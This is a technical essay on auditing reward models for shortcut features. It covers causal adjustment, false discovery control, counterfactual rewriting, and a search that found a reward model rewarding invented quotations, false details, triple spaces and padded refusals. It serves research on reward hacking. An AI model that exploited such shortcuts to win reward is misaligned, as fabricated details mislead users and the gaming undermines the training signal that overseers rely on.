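The easiest check is to write down a role for every variable the algorithm selects. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ultra-high Dimensional Variable Selection for Doubly Robust Causal Inference*, use four labels: confounders, precision variables (which affect only the outcome), instruments and null variables. They adjust for the confounders and precision variables and leave out the rest. A null variable has no direct effect on either the feature or the score, but adjusting for one can still introduce bias, as with length in the M-bias example. Text audits also need a label for possible mediators and another for unclear cases, which will probably be common.

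An auditor cannot carefully justify labels for hundreds of variables. Tazare and colleagues recommend inspecting the top-ranked covariates by hand, and Hünermund and colleagues suggest that a smaller model with defensible controls may be preferable to a large automated one. The auditor should assign the labels before seeing the estimates, which prevents them from relabelling variables until a suspected shortcut appears or disappears. This follows Rubin's rule about designing a study without its outcomes, which is useful even to someone who rejects the advice to adjust for everything.

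Next, the auditor can estimate the effect with and without each doubtful variable. If the two estimates agree, how the variable is labeled hardly matters. If they differ, *Frameworks for estimating causal effects in observational settings* warns that the change alone doesn't show which is right. In the examples above, adjustment made the estimate worse both times, moving it from 0 to −0.32 for a collider and from 1/6 to 1/2 for an instrument. *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators* (Loh and Vansteelandt, 2020) adds covariates one at a time and tracks the estimate, and it lets researchers put known common causes first and known instruments last.

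If adjusting for a variable changes the estimate, the change can be informative when the auditor is confident about the variable's role. For example, if a randomly assigned instruction is a valid instrument for length and adjusting for it changes the estimated effect of length on the score, then something unmeasured is confounding the two. Pearl adds that an unchanged estimate does not rule out selection bias, because adjusting for an instrument does not affect bias from selection on the feature and the outcome.

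Kennedy and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Discussion of "Data-driven confounder selection via Markov and Bayesian networks"*, propose a way to bound the effect when nobody can tell which controls are colliders. Suppose the controls include at most one collider and would otherwise be sufficient. Then either the full set or the set without the collider gives the right answer. The auditor can therefore estimate the effect with all the controls, then again leaving out each control in turn, and the true effect lies between the lowest and highest estimates, apart from sampling error. With 200 controls, this takes 201 regressions. Allowing for two colliders takes 20,101, which is still feasible for simple models, although the range may become too wide to be useful.

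Sensitivity analysis works for colliders as well as for the unmeasured confounders that the E-value covers. If lists appear to lower the score by 0.10 after adjustment for length, the M-bias formula shows that four equal effects of about 0.55 could produce this result even if lists had no true effect. The auditor can then judge whether style and depth plausibly have effects that large. For filtered data, a formula may not fit the filter, but the auditor can use simulation instead. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* describes this approach for genetic studies of disease. The analyst generates artificial data in which the true effect is zero, applies the assumed selection process, estimates the effect, and repeats this many times. An auditor can do the same with the developer's filtering rule. If the observed penalty for formatting falls well within the range of the simulated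 estimates, the filter alone could explain it.

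## Controlling false discoveries among many candidates

Even with the right adjustment set, chance will make some irrelevant features look important, and this happens more often as the list of candidates grows. A p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and the score were unrelated. Suppose an auditor tests 200 features, none of which is related to the score, and reports every feature with a p-value below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the auditor will report about ten false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of reporting nothing is about 1 in 28,500.

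Testing many candidates can produce a list of associations that are mostly false, even if some are real. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to measure about 10,000 concepts in survey answers. If an experiment affects 100 of them and tests at the 0.05 level detect all 100, the tests will also flag about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected concepts, so about 83% of the reported findings will be false.

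To limit false discoveries, statisticians mainly control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a screen reports at least one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when a screen reports nothing. An auditor who will test every finding by editing texts can tolerate a few false ones, so the FDR is usually the more useful target. A developer who plans to retrain a reward model based on a single finding may prefer to control the family-wise rate.

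### Three corrections applied to one list

Bonferroni's correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the target rate by the number of tests and using the result as the p-value threshold for each test. For 200 tests and a target rate of 0.05, a p-value has to be at most 0.00025. This works however the features are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

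The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the FDR. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most i × α/m, where α is the target rate, and keeps every feature up to that rank. Hemerik (2026) explains the reasoning in *Multiple Testing*. At most about m × t irrelevant features should have p-values below a threshold t. If R features have p-values that small, then m × t/R is a cautious estimate of the share of them that are irrelevant, and the procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate within α.

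Irrelevant features can be correlated in ways that invalidate this reasoning. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows for any dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 5.88 for 200 tests. The table applies all three procedures to the seven smallest p-values from a screen of 200 features. The other 193 are too large to pass any of them.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold (0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold (0.10) | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold (0.10) |
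|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.000085 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 | 0.00017 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.0015 | 0.00026 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.00025 | 0.0020 | 0.00034 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 0.00043 |
| 6 | 0.0028 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.00051 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.00025 | 0.0035 | 0.00060 |
| Features kept | | 2 | 6 | 2 |

With the cutoff at the sixth p-value, 0.0028, the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate is at most 200 × 0.0028 = 0.56 false findings among six, or 9%. Including the seventh would raise the estimate to 1.2 among seven, or 17%. Part of the method's advantage over Bonferroni comes from its more lenient target. With a target of 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg would keep only three features.

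The FDR is an average over many possible screens, so more than 10% of these six findings could be false. If all 200 features were irrelevant, every finding would be false, and the procedure would only ensure that a screen reported any findings at most 10% of the time. One of Hemerik's exercises gives a weak bound for a single screen. If the FDR is at most 0.10, the chance that half or more of the findings are false is at most 0.10/0.5, or 20%.

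Carlson prefers to control the probability of k or more false findings, for a small k that the researcher chooses. If a procedure keeps the probability of five or more false findings below 5% and reports 60 features, we can be 95% confident that at most four of the 60 are false.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR by comparing each feature with a synthetic twin that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no connection of its own to the score. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version described here, called model-X knockoffs. It has three steps:

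1. Build a twin for each feature without using the scores. Swapping any group of features with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all features and twins unchanged.
2. Fit a lasso that predicts the score from the features and twins together. For each feature, subtract the absolute coefficient of the twin from the absolute coefficient of the original. Call the difference W.
3. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate. Report the features with W ≥ t.

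An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its twin, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. If 40 features have a W of at least 0.3 and three have a W of −0.3 or less, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40 = 0.10, and all 40 pass at a target of 0.10. Because of the added 1, the method reports either at least ten features or none at this target, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg returned six above.

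Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict the score when all the other candidates are known. This removes features that predict the score only because they correlate with length, provided length is among the candidates. It also removes both members of a pair of exact duplicates, because neither adds information to the other. Since the test conditions on all the other candidates, it has the problems with mediators and colliders described earlier. In the M-bias example, lists have no effect on the score but help predict it once length is known, so knockoffs would treat lists as a true finding.

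Good twins are hard to build for text. The guarantee requires the joint distribution of the features, which researchers know only in special cases, such as when they set the features themselves or have a huge amount of unlabelled data. An auditor can generate plenty of unscored responses to help estimate the correlations among 200 features. But many text features are counts that are zero in most responses, and some combinations are impossible, such as a numbered list without any digits. A common compromise is to draw the twins from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances. Hemerik warns that when the covariances are also poorly estimated, the actual FDR can substantially exceed the target.

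Correlated features also weaken the test. Suppose two features with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.95. The simplest normal construction treats all features alike, so this one pair forces every feature in the list to have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its twin, and the lasso can hardly tell them apart.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this construction to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder features, built normally distributed twins for them, and selected 129 features at a target FDR of 10%. One of the three highest-ranked features was active in only 5% of the sentences, whereas its twin would be nonzero in practically all of them. The feature and its twin are therefore not interchangeable, so the true FDR could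 differ from 10%.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the roughly 75% of features that were not selected are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a feature can fail the test when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The initial cut may also have discarded rare but important features, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

### Testing candidates on the data that suggested them

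All these guarantees assume that the auditor chose the candidates without looking at the scores used to test them. Suppose the auditor computes p-values for 200 irrelevant features, picks the ten smallest, and applies Bonferroni as if there had been only ten tests. The threshold is then 0.005, and on average one of the 200 features will have a p-value below it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 63% instead of the intended 5%.

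A language model that reads scored responses and proposes patterns makes the same kind of selection. This selection is harder to correct for because nobody can count the patterns the model passed over.

The standard remedy is sample splitting. The auditor proposes and selects candidates on one part of the data, then tests them on the rest, correcting only for the candidates tested there. If there are ten, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 is then correct. The auditor should split the data by prompt rather than by response, because two responses to the same prompt can share the quirk that suggested a feature.

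Splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect. If a real effect is 3.5 standard errors in the full data, a Bonferroni test of 200 features on all the data would detect it 44% of the time. In half of the data, the same effect is about 2.5 standard errors. It would reach the top ten in the first half about 70% of the time and pass the test in the second half 37% of the time, so the auditor would detect it in only about 26% of audits. This loss of power is serious when human labels are scarce. For a reward model's scores, the auditor can instead use all the original data for the search and generate new responses for the test.

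Another remedy is to propose candidates without using the scores. *UNMASK* hides the labels from the language model that writes its rules, and also retests its findings on held-out data. Carlson uses an autoencoder that other researchers trained on a separate collection of texts.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the separate test matters. In the searches it examined, a language model looked for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English, and judged which patterns counted as discoveries. Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries and estimated FDRs between 0.4 and 1. Reserving half of the queries for a formal test brought the FDR down to roughly the target of 0.10 but reduced the number of true discoveries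 by 36% on average. The models studied were text and image generators rather than reward models, but an auditor who lets a language model judge its own hypotheses about a reward model has the same problem.

Repeated rounds of search further increase the risk of false discoveries if the auditor reuses the same held-out data. Once results on that data guide the next round of proposals, it no longer provides an independent test. Even with fresh data each time, an irrelevant feature tested at 0.05 in ten rounds has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The simplest remedy is to finish the search before looking at the test data and then use that data once. Wang and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction on held-out data after their evolutionary search, then use another unseen test set.

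If testing has to continue during the search, e-values are more suitable than p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the feature is irrelevant, so a large value is evidence against irrelevance. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches of new data can be multiplied to give another valid e-value. One formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is 0.5/√p, which gives 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.7 for p = 0.5. Three successive batches with p = 0.01 would give a combined e-value of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

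To select k features, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg requires the k-th largest e-value to be at least m/(kα), where m is the number of candidates and α is the target false discovery rate. With 200 candidates and a target of 0.10, a feature passing alone would need an e-value of at least 2,000, but 20 features with e-values of at least 100 would all pass. The procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the features.

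But the auditor must fix m in advance, and allowing for 200 candidates but testing only 50 makes every threshold four times higher than necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In its standard form, the model that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a broad category of evidence for each earlier hypothesis and none of the outputs. In their experiments, DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reached 50, and it made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same FDR guarantee.

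### Several responses to one prompt

Auditors often sample several responses to each prompt. These responses share a topic and difficulty, so their scores tend to be similar. Eight responses to one prompt therefore contain less information than single responses to eight prompts. Treating them as independent makes the standard errors too small, which makes the p-values too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. If SE is the ordinary standard error of an average score over n responses, the clustered version is

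√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses to the same prompt. If such responses tend to be above or below average together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. If the ordinary error is too small by the factor found on DROP, a test that uses it at the nominal 5% level would flag an irrelevant feature about half the time. Correcting for the number of features would not fix this, because the p-values are wrong before the correction is applied.

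The ordinary standard error of a feature's effect can be too small when several responses share a prompt, and the size of the error depends on how much the feature varies within prompts. A common approximation corrects for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (c − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂, where c is the number of responses per prompt and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the within-prompt correlations of the feature and of the unexplained part of the score. Whether a response contains code blocks, for example, depends mostly on the prompt, so ρ₁ is high. With eight responses per prompt, ρ₁ = 0.8 and ρ₂ = 0.5, the standard error should be 1.9 times the ordinary one. A feature that varies as much within prompts as between them needs almost no correction, because its ρ₁ is close to zero.

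An alternative is to resample whole prompts, with all their responses, and measure how much the estimate varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this for groups of related test items. Both approaches need many prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas for clustered errors can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. A screen also needs very small p-values to be accurate. A test that randomly shuffles the scores, for example, needs at least 3,999 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.00025.

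### Correlated features

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR when the tests are independent or under a form of positive dependence in which small p-values tend to occur together. Hemerik notes that it often works in practice outside these conditions, especially with two-sided tests. But Carlson considers the dependence among autoencoder features too complicated for an auditor to assume any particular form. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) points out that dependence can raise the FDR above its target even for normally distributed test statistics, although never by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Benjamini–Yekutieli accounts for this by dividing the target FDR by that factor.

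Correlated features can mislead an auditor even when the false discovery rate guarantee holds. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) simulated biological datasets with 10,000 features, none of which had a real effect. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 reported no features in more than 95% of the datasets, consistent with its guarantee, but in some of the others it reported as many as a fifth of all features. In real metabolite data with about 65 features and randomly shuffled labels, it sometimes reported around 85% of them. When one member of a correlated group looks significant by chance, the rest often do too, so a long list of findings is not evidence that at least some of them are real.

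Near-duplicates of a real finding cause a different problem, because they loosen the threshold for weaker candidates. Suppose the strongest feature in the table above had nine near-duplicates with equally small p-values. The list would then have 209 candidates, and the feature with a p-value of 0.006 would move from rank 7 to rank 16, where the threshold is 0.0077. It would now pass, although the evidence for it has not changed. The auditor should therefore merge duplicates before testing and count each remaining group of similar findings as one.

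Benjamini–Yekutieli is the simplest protection against unknown dependence between tests, but in the table it eliminated four of the six findings. In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, Bonferroni and similar methods had the fewest false positives but missed the most real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg found the most real effects but produced many bursts of false ones, and Benjamini–Yekutieli was in between. If the auditor knows how the test statistics depend on each other, the procedure in Fithian and Lei's (2020) *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* always makes at least as many discoveries as Benjamini–Yekutieli.

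Shuffling is more practical when the dependence is unknown. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the scores among responses to the same prompt and reruns the whole screen each time. This breaks the link between scores and features but keeps the correlations among features intact. If the real screen flagged 30 features and 8% of the shuffled screens flagged 30 or more, the length of the list is weak evidence that any of the features matters. Carlson recommends a similar check with made-up treatment assignments.

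### Inflated and trivial effects

A feature that passes a strict test will usually look more important than it is. Suppose a feature's true effect on the score is 0.10 and the standard error of the estimate is 0.05. To pass Bonferroni with 200 candidates, the estimate has to be at least 0.18. This happens about 5% of the time, and the estimates that pass average 0.20, twice the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), it is worst when many candidates are close to the top, which is likely in a long list of text features.

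Estimating the effect again on held-out data removes the bias, because errors in the new estimate did not influence which candidates were selected. The replication must also be large enough. If the auditor plans it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 at the 5% level, it has only a 29% chance of detecting a real shortcut whose true effect is 0.10.

Without new data, the auditor can shrink the estimates towards zero or use intervals that account for the selection. *MUSE* (2025) describes shrinkage as a partial correction. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals that are valid for the winners actually selected, and notes that many other methods are valid only on average over the winners that might have been selected.

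Large samples have the opposite problem, because they make trivial effects significant. Suppose half of 100,000 independent responses have some feature, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. An effect of 0.03 is nearly five standard errors from zero and easily passes a Bonferroni correction, but in a Bradley–Terry comparison it gives the response with the feature only a 50.7% chance of winning. Almost every feature of a text has at least a slight association with its score, so with enough data almost every candidate becomes a true discovery and controlling the FDR no longer shortens the list.

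The auditor therefore needs to set a minimum effect in advance, ideally one based on how the score will be used. In the idealised formula for RLHF, an effect of 0.07 doubles the odds of a feature when β is 0.1. An auditor who considers a doubling acceptable could test whether each effect exceeds 0.07 instead of whether it differs from zero. This test is stricter than discarding estimates below 0.07, because it also accounts for sampling error.

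### Real associations that are not shortcuts

In all these methods, a false discovery is a feature that has no association with the score, or none after accounting for the other variables in the statistical model. In the earlier example with two authors, long responses scored 0.36 higher only because the author who wrote at length was also more accurate. With 10,000 responses, that difference would be about 18 standard errors from zero. Benjamini–Hochberg would count length as a true discovery, even though the scoring model ignores it. The difference would also appear in held-out data, because the same authors wrote those responses.

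A list with a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10% could still consist largely of features that the model does not use. On sentiment data, for instance, *UNMASK* found that the classifier exploited none of the features tested. Other features on the list may be harmless, or part of the intended attribute, such as accuracy itself. A lower target rate removes more coincidences but does not distinguish these cases.

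## Testing whether a reward model relies on a feature

To find out whether a reward model relies on a feature that survived the statistical corrections, an auditor has to change the feature and score the text again. Auditors usually estimate the effect by averaging the score difference over many counterfactual pairs, each made up of an original text and its changed version. If adding a list raises the scores of three answers by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.4.

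The result can depend on which responses the auditor edits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that adding a feature to texts that lack it may change the score by a very different amount than removing it from texts that have it. For a feature that is still rare, the effect of adding it is more useful to measure, because that is the change in score a language model would get in training if it started using the feature.

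A short program can strip bold markers from a text without changing anything else. But changing most features requires a language model to rewrite the text, and language models rarely change only what they are instructed to change.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and to change nothing else. Whether a review starts with a vowel should not affect its score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and FsfairX, the reward model they used, gives lower scores to text with typos. The table shows the scores for one review.

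| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, all of which comes from the typos. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, removes this error by having GPT-4o rewrite its own version back again and comparing the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As they misspelled a larger share of the words, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The single-rewrite error is sometimes smaller. Both methods gave estimates near zero for the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero.

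Rewriting a response twice cancels out an unintended change only if the rewriter makes the same change when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Suppose lists have no effect on the score and bold text adds 0.4. If the rewriter puts words in bold whenever it adds a list, and removes the bold whenever it removes the list, then the versions with lists always have bold text and the others never do. Rewriting once and rewriting twice then both produce an estimated effect of 0.4 for lists.

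RATE also assumes that the rewriter's side effects and the feature contribute separately to the score. Both versions in a RATE pair are in the rewriter's polished prose, so the estimate measures the feature's effect in polished prose. If a reward model penalises padding only in well-written answers, RATE will estimate a penalty that does not apply to clumsy ones.

On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a rewriter lengthens text in a particular way, and other kinds of padding may have different effects. Reber and colleagues also tested a reward model designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. RATE's estimate of the improvement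 on length was smaller than the improvement had appeared to be.

Rewriting is cheap. Both rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

### A search with two aims

RATE tests features that people have already named. Wang and colleagues built a search that also proposes the features, and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as requests for how-to guides and questions about the assistant's political opinions, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

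For each prompt, a language model then read several answers with their scores and suggested features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores it saw, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst. This was meant to steer the suggestions towards features that people would dislike. They also didn't tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, since it might then have listed biases described in its training data. After merging similar suggestions, they started each topic with 64 candidate features.

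The two aims are a higher score from the reward model and low approval from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compares two versions of each response, one with the feature and one without. A feature's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A feature counts as a bias only if its win rate is below 0.5.

The search runs for five rounds on each topic. In each round, GPT-5 mini edits responses to 16 or 32 prompts to add each candidate feature. The search drops the candidates that do worst on either aim and keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both aims. A language model then writes four variations of each remaining candidate for the next round. With 16 kept per round, this comes to 320 candidates per topic.

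Wang and colleagues then tested the last ten candidates in each topic more strictly, on held-out prompts. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did the rewriting, and a candidate had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test on both aims. Removing duplicates and features that people would not mind left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

For the final test, they used prompts that no earlier step had used and required at least two of the three rewriters to show the effect. This is a partial conjunction test, and its combined p-value is twice the second-smallest of the three p-values. They multiplied that by 17, the number of candidates, and required a result below 0.01. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.6 give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, so a candidate can pass even if one rewriter shows no significant effect.

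### What the search found

Ten of the 17 candidates passed on both the score and the judge. Three passed on the score only, two on the judge only, and two on neither. The table shows six of the candidates and lists the results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge win rate | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | both |
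| Uncited quotation from a named official | made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | both |
| Suggests seeing a mental health professional | conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | both |
| Encourages gathering evidence | conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | both |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | score |
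| Long bullets instead of short lines | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | judge |

The last row, for long bullets, shows why one rewriter is not enough. The three estimates average 2.54, which would put the feature among the strongest findings, but nearly all of that average comes from GPT-5 mini. Only 77% of the rewritten responses had the feature, and 30% of the originals already had it.

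GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. It was also the only rewriter in the search rounds, so the search probably favoured features that match its habits, although heavier editing by GPT-5 mini could produce the same pattern. Alternating rewriters between rounds would reduce any such bias with little extra effort.

The table shows how the candidates that led from a typo to the triple spaces fared in each round.

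| Round | Candidate | Change in score | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised both early versions. They presumably survived because the judge rated them so low that few candidates could beat them on that objective. A search that kept only the features with the largest effects on the score would have dropped them before they led to the spacing feature.

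When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs each, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in seven. The average over the 20 topics is only about 0.07, so pooling them would have suggested that spacing hardly affects the reward model. This is a strong reason to test each topic separately, even though it multiplies the number of tests.

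The finding that matters most in practice is that the reward model favors invented facts. The uncited quotations appeared on prompts about events that never happened, where an honest answer can say little. In one example, a response that declined to confirm a newspaper's correction gained a quoted denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Suspecting a broader problem, Wang and colleagues wrote their own description, which asked for specific but subtly false details about the event. Adding these details raised the score by an average of 2.52 (± 0.51), although the judge preferred the responses with them only 15.6% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry comparison, a difference of 2.52 gives the response with the false details a 93% chance of winning.

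### Search depth and planted biases

Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds of variation improved the search. They compared five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round, keeping the total at 320 candidates. The five-round search did best, both in the number of biases that survived validation and in a measure that adds up their effects and discounts similar ones. The single round did worst. But they ran each configuration only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any surviving biases, so a different random start could have changed the order.

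To check whether the method misses biases, the researchers planted some using three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. When a response had the planted feature, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted it from the simulated judge's score, with random noise added. They then counted how often the step that generates the initial candidates proposed the planted feature. It did so most often when a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share did not. Each rate is based on ten attempts, so a feature proposed in five of them has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

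The language model still proposed relevant features when noise almost hid the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't strictly follow the scores. The result also makes the test less reassuring, because a language model asked how chatbot answers differ would mention openings, headers and lists anyway. Odd features like triple spaces would be a harder test, but the experiment left out the later rounds, where the triple spaces came from.

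### What the edits may have changed besides the feature

Wang and colleagues define a pair as two rewrites, one with the feature and one without, but to save money they used the original response as the version without it. Their estimates are therefore single-rewrite estimates, with the weakness that the vowel experiment exposed. Using three rewriters protects against unintended changes that only one of them tends to make, but not against changes they all tend to make, and all three may well correct typos.

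They ran several checks on the pairs. GPT-5 mini rated at least 95% of each rewriter's edits at 9 or 10 out of 10 for making minimal changes, though a third of the edits it rated were its own. In another check, a language model guessed the feature from a pair, and its guess had essentially the right meaning 93% of the time. These checks would catch a careless rewrite, but not a small unintended change that affects the reward model's score.

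Some confirmed biases may also be mislabeled. Wang and colleagues print three examples for the advice about mental health professionals, and two of the original responses are bare refusals. One reads "I can't help with that," and its rewrite adds a sentence suggesting professional support, which more than triples the length. The reward model may be rewarding the advice, or it may reward any sentence that makes a refusal less curt. The printed examples for another confirmed feature, describing the mistakes that get people caught, are also refusals with an added sentence.

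A placebo edit would separate these explanations. The auditor adds a bland sentence, as long as the advice, to the same refusals and subtracts the change in score it causes from the change caused by the advice. If the advice raises the score by 2.8 and the bland sentence raises it by 2.5, the content of the advice accounts for only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations raise the same issue. A description that the search finds may be a special case of a broader bias, or may only correlate with it. Training the reward model to ignore uncited quotations might leave its preference for other invented details unchanged.

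### The judge as reference

If a reward model and a judge share a fault, the search cannot detect it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows how large a shared fault can be. It used RATE to build pairs for five features and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three commercial language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. With such a judge, the win rate would be above 0.5, so the rule of Wang and colleagues would never count a preference for sycophancy as a bias, however strong the reward model's preference was. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is newer and may be less prone to this, but they did not compare its verdicts with human votes.

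Human votes also help distinguish a bias from a preference that people share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so people mostly preferred the lists too. On vague answers and on jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

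Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges each err on 20% of cases, their majority errs on about 6% when their errors are independent and on 20% when they all err on the same cases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that a majority vote helped little. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges to supply the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The model trained with that judge then declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including ones it had never seen in training. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the two models trained on it declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had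 known. Accuracy and abstention rates were not unusual.

The judge can also be biased towards one rewriter. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave Claude Haiku 4.5's versions the highest win rate for 11 of the 17 candidates in the search. For one candidate, advice to gather evidence, the win rate was 0.55 for Claude Haiku 4.5's versions and 0.11 for Grok 4.1 Fast's. Either Claude Haiku 4.5 adds undesirable features more gracefully, or the judge prefers the style of its own model family.

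The 0.5 threshold can also miss shortcuts. Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, enough to win 71% of Bradley–Terry comparisons. The judge had no preference, so the phrase does not count as a bias. But it is still a shortcut because it raises the score without improving the answer, and training a language model against that score would reward it for ending every answer with the phrase.

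The auditor could instead keep every feature with a clear effect on the score and use the judge only to sort the list. People would then vote on the features that the judge doesn't penalize. Even voting on all 17 candidates, with 100 pairs each and three votes per pair, would take only 5,100 votes.

All of these results come from one reward model in the Skywork-V2 family. Wang and colleagues tested only this model because of the cost of the judge. Later, *RewardExplainer (2026)* generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by a different model, RM-Mistral-7B, and kept six suspected biases after a counterfactual filter. They include redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were also from the Skywork-V2 family.

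### Intervening on internal features

An auditor with access to the reward model's internals can change the feature inside the network instead of rewriting the response. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations makes this practical. The auditor sets one feature to zero while the model processes a response and observes how the score changes. The text stays the same, which avoids the unintended edits a rewriter can introduce.

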